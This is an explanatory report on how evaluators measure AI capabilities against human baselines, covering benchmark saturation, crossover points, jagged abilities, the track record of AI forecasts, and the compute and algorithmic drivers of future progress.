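# Uncertainty about the trajectory of AI capabilities, and how evaluators tell when a model surpasses people at a task

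## How AI capabilities are measured against people

AI companies, universities, government institutes and specialist testing firms evaluate AI models by setting them tasks and scoring the results. Many also give people the same tasks for comparison. This comparison has become more important because nobody can reliably predict how fast AI will improve. Some evaluators have concluded that developers and governments should measure when a model becomes better than people at each task, rather than plan around a predicted date for "human-level AI".

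### Models, agents and benchmarks

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Developers first train such a model on enormous amounts of text, images and other data. They then refine it, partly with human feedback and partly with practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In December 2026 the group includes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 family. The group changes quickly. Of the eighteen models with results in Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test made of questions that people find easy, sixteen came out after the question-writing ended in late July.

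An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. The software around the model, called scaffolding or a harness, connects it to those tools and controls what it can carry over from one step to the next. This software can greatly change the model's score. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, with the harness of ARC Prize, which runs the test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Both scores are correct, but they measure different systems built on the same model.

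Evaluators compare AI systems using benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of a testing company, combines nine benchmarks into one index. One of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, gives a model 66 tasks to carry out through a computer's command line, three times each, and automatic tests mark each attempt as a pass or fail. In HLE-Diamond, the model answers 1,000 questions in its own words, and another language model judges whether each answer matches the reference. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each make up a quarter of the index. These weights are a choice, and a user who cares only about coding might rank the models differently.

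Even on one benchmark, the same answers can yield very different scores. *Humanity's First Exam* puts every question to a model six times. If c of the six answers are right, the ordinary score for that question is c/6. A stricter score is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right, which is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that gets five of the six right has an ordinary score of 83% and a strict score of 33%. The benchmark's toughest measure requires four right answers on each of four versions of a question, sixteen in all. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on the sixteen-answer measure (63.0% against 92.4%). The larger gap may not matter to someone who checks each answer and can ask again, but it is probably the relevant one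 for a process that runs unattended all day.

### Human baselines and saturation

Evaluators can compare these percentages with human performance only after people have taken the same test. Those people's results are the human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving participants the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model, and recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

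*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, drew its human baseline from a very different group. Its 24 specialists had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two specialists attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. That standard is much higher than a typical adult's performance, and higher than a typical specialist's, yet a model that beat either this baseline or a typical adult could get the same headline about AI surpassing humans.

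*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) treats "human-level" claims as dependent on the benchmark and the people sampled, and criticizes small convenience samples and missing error margins. One modest remedy is to disclose who took part, so that readers can at least see whom the model was compared with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how evaluators recruited them and how much time they had.

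A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that their results no longer show which is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. It is near 1 when the gap is too small to distinguish from chance and near 0 when the gap is clear. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation.

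That count depends on how Akhtar and Reuel's team calculate the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. For a hypothetical benchmark with 10,000 questions, a top score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 90%, the index is about 0.78 with the square root (100 questions) and practically zero with all 10,000. When the team switched to the full number as a check, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed largely intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band, although most of the moves were to a neighbouring band. The ranking is therefore more robust than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

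Akhtar and colleagues stress that reaching human level and saturating a benchmark are separate events. Models can pass a human baseline of 65% and still have scores that spread out above it, or their scores can bunch together well below it. Saturation shortens the time a benchmark stays useful. Artificial Analysis now lists several once-standard tests as legacy evaluations, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam. Evaluators can still use a saturated benchmark to confirm that models have overtaken the people who took it, but they need a harder test with a new human baseline to measure how far ahead the models are or which one leads.

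### Jagged capabilities

As of December 2026, the best models solve open problems in mathematics and work for long stretches as agents. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) already put Anthropic's Mythos at a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person up to 16 hours. Models are far less capable at physical work, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still finds stability and reliability insufficient in complex real-world tasks.

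Researchers call this uneven profile jagged because a model excels at some hard tasks and fails at some easier ones. (*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats an attribution of the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.) Anthropic's Claude models provide current examples of both the strengths and the failures.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it working with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), stating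 that the formal statement was the right one, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects to crediting AI alone, since Alpöge guided the work over months. That is fair, but generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis without Claude. The proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but it did not test one against the other.

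*Humanity's First Exam* shows AI models' weaknesses on questions that take a person about a minute, such as counting overlapping objects in a picture or finding where an arrow points. On the vision questions, Claude Fable 5.2's chance of getting all sixteen answers right averaged 62.4%.

Two filters bias the comparison behind that figure against the models. Google DeepMind's team picked questions that earlier models had gotten wrong, and kept them only if at least three of four people had solved the original version. Even so, a single person got 90.8% of the original questions right, while Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% of the full set right on a single try. Each person answered each question only once, so a person's sixteen-answer score is unknown. The model is therefore not clearly worse than people overall, but the two tend to get different kinds of question wrong. People did worst at logical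 deduction, which models almost always solve. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' least accurate categories and among the easiest for people. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

There is no single date on which AI "reaches human level". According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), AI passed experts on graduate-level science questions within roughly a year of late 2023. The paper also cites a 2026 figure showing that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. An overall date would have to average over such cases, and it would depend on how much weight each task was given.

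### The crossover point, and the argument for measuring it

The crossover point is the moment when an AI system first outperforms a stated group of people on a stated task under stated conditions. This event is narrow enough to date, but the date depends on the human baseline and equally on the conditions. On GPQA, a benchmark of science questions, Margondai and colleagues report that PhD-level experts in the relevant fields scored 65%, while the best model scored 39% when the benchmark appeared. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting errors they identified themselves, and using that baseline could change the crossover date. In an older comparison on AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the people scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. At that time, the agents had passed the crossover point for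 the short version of the work but not for the long one.

The case for tracking these points runs as follows.

1. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will gain a given ability.
2. Different abilities pass human level at different times.
3. Some of those crossover points change what people can safely use a model for.
4. Developers and governments should therefore measure crossover points as they happen.

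Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue or speed up dramatically before 2030, and find little expert consensus on which is most likely. The Riemann hypothesis illustrates this uncertainty. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude could not prove it. According to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), forecasters a week before the proof still expected one in 2035.

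Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that, because public institutions cannot rely on any single forecast, they should monitor capabilities to notice when new kinds of harm, dependency or delegation become plausible, and agree in advance which controls each finding would trigger. Companies do something similar with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. Such a plan is appealing because it works whether progress is slow or fast. It also eases what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early can lock in ineffective rules and waiting can leave society exposed.

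However, the conclusion needs two further premises. The first is that evaluators can measure quickly and accurately enough. Margondai and colleagues find that models have repeatedly gone from well below experts to matching or beating them in one to two years, which leaves little time to design a test, recruit people and publish. The second is that surpassing people is the right thing to watch for. A model may become dangerous well before that. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, and a model can give that help without outperforming an expert at anything.

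The next two sections check the claim about prediction against the record of past forecasts and against what researchers know about the causes of progress. The section on what it means to surpass people covers whether AI really overtakes people at different abilities at different times, or only seems to because the definitions differ. The sections on human baselines, on the time a task takes a person, and on test results that overstate or understate ability all cover whether evaluators can measure well enough. The section on projecting benchmark trends covers whether extrapolation could replace measurement. The section on deployment decisions covers whether the points at which AI overtakes people change what is safe, and whether they are the right trigger for safeguards.

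## How past forecasts of AI capability compare with what happened

People have published enough dated predictions about AI to test whether anyone can reliably predict its progress. Predictions have been fairly good for some benchmark scores a year ahead and poor for achievements several years ahead. There is almost no record for general AI, because predictions of when AI will match people at everything are mostly for the 2030s or later. For now, critics can only examine how much those predicted dates shift and what they depend on.

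### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast AI progress. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The best system at the time got 6.9% on MATH. When Steinhardt's group released that benchmark, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

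*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts for four benchmarks with the results as of June 2022. The central predictions were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the best systems scored 50.3% and about 68%. Forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on recognizing actions in videos and somewhat slower on recognizing images altered to fool the model, but forecasters had given both results a reasonable probability.

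The contest's design may explain part of the miss, because Hypermind limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, saw a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU result inside Lifland's 90% interval, the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Lifland thought the MATH result would very likely have been above the interval anyway. The timing was also unlucky, since Google published its 50.3% on the day the question closed. But neither the width limit nor the timing affected a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score, which Steinhardt bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

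Some forecasters did much better the next year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares predictions from the summer of 2022, just after the surprise, with the scores of June 2023. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU by a wide margin. These results suggest that people can adjust quickly to a jump once they have seen it, though two questions are too few to show that anyone had learned to forecast AI.

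Looking further ahead was harder, even for people who forecast well in other fields. In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting many kinds of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. Superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results eventually achieved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test). The domain experts did better, at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, but also underestimated progress. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology doesn't fully explain their low AI forecasts. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

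The forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict scores for the end of the year. Most were fairly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The results below are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
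|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five median forecasts were almost exactly right, though the forecasters had some help. After OpenAI's o3 raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, the organizers updated the reference figures a few weeks into the survey.

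The RE-Bench result bears on the case for measuring crossover points because the median forecaster correctly predicted, a year ahead, that AI would score above 1, the level set by human experts. The result covers only five of the seven tasks, and the tasks are much tidier than real research. Still, it is a counterexample to the sweeping claim that nobody can say when AI will overtake people at any task.

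The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects than on questions about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2%, about three times the true share.

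### Forecasts that were too high

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, and *AI 2027* was further off on the same benchmark. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published this scenario of very rapid progress in April 2025. In it, coding agents score 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year.

Predictions about AI as a whole have a long history of overestimating progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work people can do within twenty years. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades that as mostly false, though it is hard to grade because AI's capabilities are uneven across tasks. The same collection includes Aidan McLau's prediction of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series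 models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which none did.

Forecasts of benchmark results since 2021 have tended to underestimate progress, but not consistently enough for planners to simply move every predicted date earlier. A planner who had learned from MATH to expect progress to far exceed forecasts every year would have overestimated progress in coding in 2025.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

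Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025. On 14 January 2026 she predicted how the best models' time horizon would grow that year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the time of her prediction, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks, at about five hours.

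In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) starts from the trend between 2019 and 2025, when the time horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year. Two doublings would turn five hours into 20, so the trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. She gave about a 60% chance to a result between around 15 hours (her 20th percentile) and around 40 hours (her 80th).

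Cotra withdrew the forecast on 5 March, ten months before it came due. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Its successors needed only one more doubling in ten months to reach her median, and time horizons were doubling about twice a year or faster. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Cotra relied more on the model's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person over eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Her new guess for the time horizon at the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

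This miss differs from the one on MATH. Cotra's January forecast followed the trend and added a margin for faster growth, and a single model release made it look too low, though no measurement had yet proved it wrong. *Cognitive Dark Matter* gives a horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, which is within her original range. Her new forecast may be impossible to score, because she doubts that METR can build enough long tasks to measure a horizon of 100 hours. If it can't, the published figures could end the year close to her January median even if she was right to abandon it.

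Something similar happened to a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate, which is much shorter than the horizon at 50%. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, already above the public's forecast for December and within half an hour of the other two. The record could only rise in the more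 than seven months left, so all three medians were likely to end up too low.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI moving faster than most forecasters expected. It also shows how much a forecast's accuracy depends on how far ahead it is made. The one-year forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the result. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

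Forecasts placed research mathematics further in the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey that asked AI researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal within 22 years. For solving long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize Problem, the figure was 27 years, the longest of the 39 tasks. The Clay Mathematics Institute had named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with $1 million for each, and people had solved only one. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it tried, so the forecasts did not include decades of waiting for a lab to try.

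Forecasts made in 2025 gave earlier dates than previous ones, but they were still too late. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September of that year for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2025 the Metaculus crowd predicted that the next Millennium problem would be solved, by people or machines, in September 2031, and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059.

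The first solution came on 8 September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. After 88 hours, the agents had proved that a smoothly driven flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed at some point in the fluid becomes infinite. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean. On 20 November, Williams reports, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the same problem. Alpöge released the Riemann proof the same day.

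Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so LEAP's 10% is not a failed forecast in the way that Hypermind's MATH range was. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least even odds by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. Some gave low answers because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. The survey's forecast of 27 years is harder to defend, since AI took three. McLau's rejected forecast for 2025 was off by less than nine months.

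One of LEAP's experts explained their forecast by writing that current AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. The Navier–Stokes proof built on a known technique, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain. But nobody had managed to complete it for the Millennium version of the problem, so the result was clearly not easy. The expert anticipated reasonably well how the model would work, but badly underestimated what it could achieve that way.

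Even testing a model directly gave little warning. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a known result on a related question. The proof of the hypothesis came just over three months later. This matters for the proposal to measure abilities as they appear, because evaluators can't tell how long a failure will last from a test of one model with one amount of effort.

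### Dates for general AI

The longest series of forecast dates for general AI comes from surveys of researchers, and those dates have not moved steadily earlier or later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a median date of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". A 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave 2060 for human-level AI. That project also resurveyed some people from an earlier survey, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. These surveys asked different people slightly different questions, so small gaps between their dates mean little.

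The AI Impacts surveys allow a better comparison because their wording stayed nearly the same. They define high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants.

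In both of the last two surveys, researchers forecast dates for the same 32 specific tasks. Those dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and eleven moved later, while the date for general AI moved thirteen times as far. Some change is understandable, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys. But if researchers worked out the date for general AI from their views on particular abilities, it should not have moved so much further than the task dates. Many probably have no worked-out estimate and answer from a general impression of AI progress.

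The effect of wording supports that reading. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and their answers came to 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers came to 34 years. That difference is larger than the shift from 2022 to 2023. The shift was still real, because even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years from the combined answers in 2022.

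The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The forecast was 2116, down from 2164 in the 2022 survey. That is 69 years later than the same survey's 2047 date for human-level AI, although the two events sound almost the same, so quoting only the 2047 date gives an incomplete picture of what experts expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap partly by describing the later date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. However, the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues list respondents ignoring this instruction among several possible explanations, but say they do not know the cause.

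So far, accuracy on short-range questions has not shown which long-range forecasters to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on resolved questions and their views on the risks humanity faces this century. In the survey for 2025, people who expected general AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, according to Epoch AI. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibrating its methods, and that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

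Current forecasts give dates for different events. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and most intellectual work is automated by 2028. Some of its authors expected general AI later than that. Lifland, who co-wrote it, had a median of around 2031 at one point. In spring 2026, LEAP asked about a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if this happens before 2100, experts expect it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. After allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, a rough interpolation from the experts' other answers puts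 their even-odds date in the late 2050s.

At the start of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published on 13 November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Revising the forecast was a sensible response to a large surprise, but the new forecast assumes that other fields will follow mathematics, where a computer can check every step of an answer.

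Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Patel published two weeks later, Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Patel and Erdil are therefore closer than their dates of 2030 and 2040 make them look. Full automation is harder to achieve than matching experts if it includes physical work, and someone who takes Erdil's 20% seriously would have to prepare for much the same next few years as someone who agrees with Patel.

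## Why the pace of future progress is uncertain

Recent progress in AI has come from more computing power, better algorithms, more training after the initial phase, and more computing time per answer. Forecasters can project computing power fairly well for a few years ahead, but they have much less evidence for projecting the rest. They know least about how much AI will speed up AI research.

### Computing power and algorithms

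*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades, and that spending on chips has multiplied by about 2.5 each year for the last ten years. Together these give almost fourfold growth a year, close to the actual growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Bengio and colleagues put that growth at fivefold. Over five years, compute would multiply by about 1,000 at the fourfold rate and about 3,000 at the fivefold rate.

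Physical limits probably won't stop this growth before 2030. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs that year to need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and think the United States is building enough supply for runs of around 10 gigawatts. They cite an estimate that chipmakers could support a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which is ten times the size the current trend requires.

Investment is harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the compute for a frontier training run cost about $500 million, and expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If those models don't earn enough, companies may cut their spending, and compute would grow much more slowly. So far, though, revenue growth has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew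 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times in 2026. Part of that increase comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would rise even if neither company sped up.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Bengio and colleagues cite a best estimate of threefold improvement a year, but the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. To estimate yearly growth in "effective compute", Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5, 2.5 and 3 to get about 11, which they round down to 10. Replacing the 3, the factor for algorithms, with 2 gives 7.5, and replacing it with 6 gives 22.5. After five years, the lower rate gives about 24,000 times today's effective compute and the higher rate nearly 6 million times, with the same assumptions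 about hardware and spending.

Even with a perfect forecast of effective compute, we would not know what the models could do with it. Developers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, to estimate how much a model's error will fall as compute increases. Under a typical scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same fraction. Bengio and colleagues report that this pattern has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. But the error is a technical measure, such as how well a model predicts text, and it can fall without the model becoming much more useful. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in ability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

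### Later training and computing time per answer

After the initial phase of training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. This works well in mathematics and coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, notes that the method is harder to use when nobody can clearly define success or quickly check it, as when a scientist decides what to study next.

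Reinforcement learning has worked better than most of the industry expected a year ago. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report of a discussion Dwarkesh Patel hosted with three AI researchers, gives one explanation. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, credits an intermediate stage in which developers train the model on large amounts of generated reasoning. He estimates that this stage brings a model 80% of the way to the level it reaches after reinforcement learning. If so, a forecaster who looked only at spending on reinforcement learning would miss the source of most of the gain.

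Models also do better when they use more computing time on an answer, for example by comparing several lines of reasoning, so a model's ability is not fixed at release. OpenAI put thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, so anyone predicting its solution would have had to predict the budget as well as the model. The cost of repeating what AI can already do is easier to project. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

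Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time that reasoning models arrived. Within a few months, developers had expanded reinforcement learning, given models more computing time and had them write out their reasoning, so researchers can't easily separate the effects of these methods. On the fourth measure, an index made from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, progress stayed on a single straight line. The benchmark allows a model five submissions and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If that is the reason, the acceleration on the other measures partly reflects what developers chose to train for, and it may not extend to work that can't be turned into checkable exercises.

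### Three paths to 2030

Bengio and colleagues describe three plausible paths for AI, with slower, continued or faster progress. They worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to turn these into four detailed scenarios, splitting the slower path into a stall and a slowdown.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Larger training runs and stronger reasoning systems stop paying off, compute runs short or investment drops, and no major new algorithm appears |
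| Slowdown | The work of a useful computer assistant that cannot robustly learn new skills | Reasoning methods carry over poorly to new fields, and shortages of money, hardware, data and energy limit growth |
| Continuation | Many professional computer tasks that take a person a month, with only high-level direction | Compute and data keep growing, and researchers overcome weaknesses such as poor learning on the job |
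| Acceleration | Cognitive work at or above human level, with physical work mostly still behind | Major new algorithms, and AI that contributes more and more to its own development |

The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts five scenarios into the same three paths. Bengio and colleagues also give a historical precedent for each path. Passenger aircraft speeds rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while computer chips kept improving exponentially for five decades. These precedents show that each path is possible, but they don't help much in predicting which one AI will follow. An engineer extrapolating aircraft speeds in 1955 would have had as much data as one who later extrapolated improvements in chips.

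Since Bengio and colleagues published the scenarios in February 2026, events have favored the faster ones. They extended the trend in software tasks and suggested that AI could complete tasks lasting several hours with an 80% success rate by 2027. By May 2026, METR had already measured just over three hours for a preview of Mythos. A stall that began in 2025 now looks very unlikely, but one could still begin in 2027 if investors lose patience or current training methods reach their limits.

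### Why smooth gains can look like jumps

Even when overall progress is steady, particular abilities can seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted that improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

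A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. The arithmetic tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When Schaeffer's team instead counted how much of each answer was wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size.

A ten-step task shows how this happens. Suppose a grader gives credit only if every step is right, and a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, regardless of the others. The chance of passing is p¹⁰. At 80% per step the model passes 11% of the time, at 90% it passes 35%, and at 95% it passes 60%. The error rate per step only halves each time, but the model goes from usually failing to usually passing. With a hundred steps, the change comes at a higher accuracy per step and is more abrupt. The model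 passes 0.6% of the time at 95% per step, 37% at 99%, and 90% at 99.9%.

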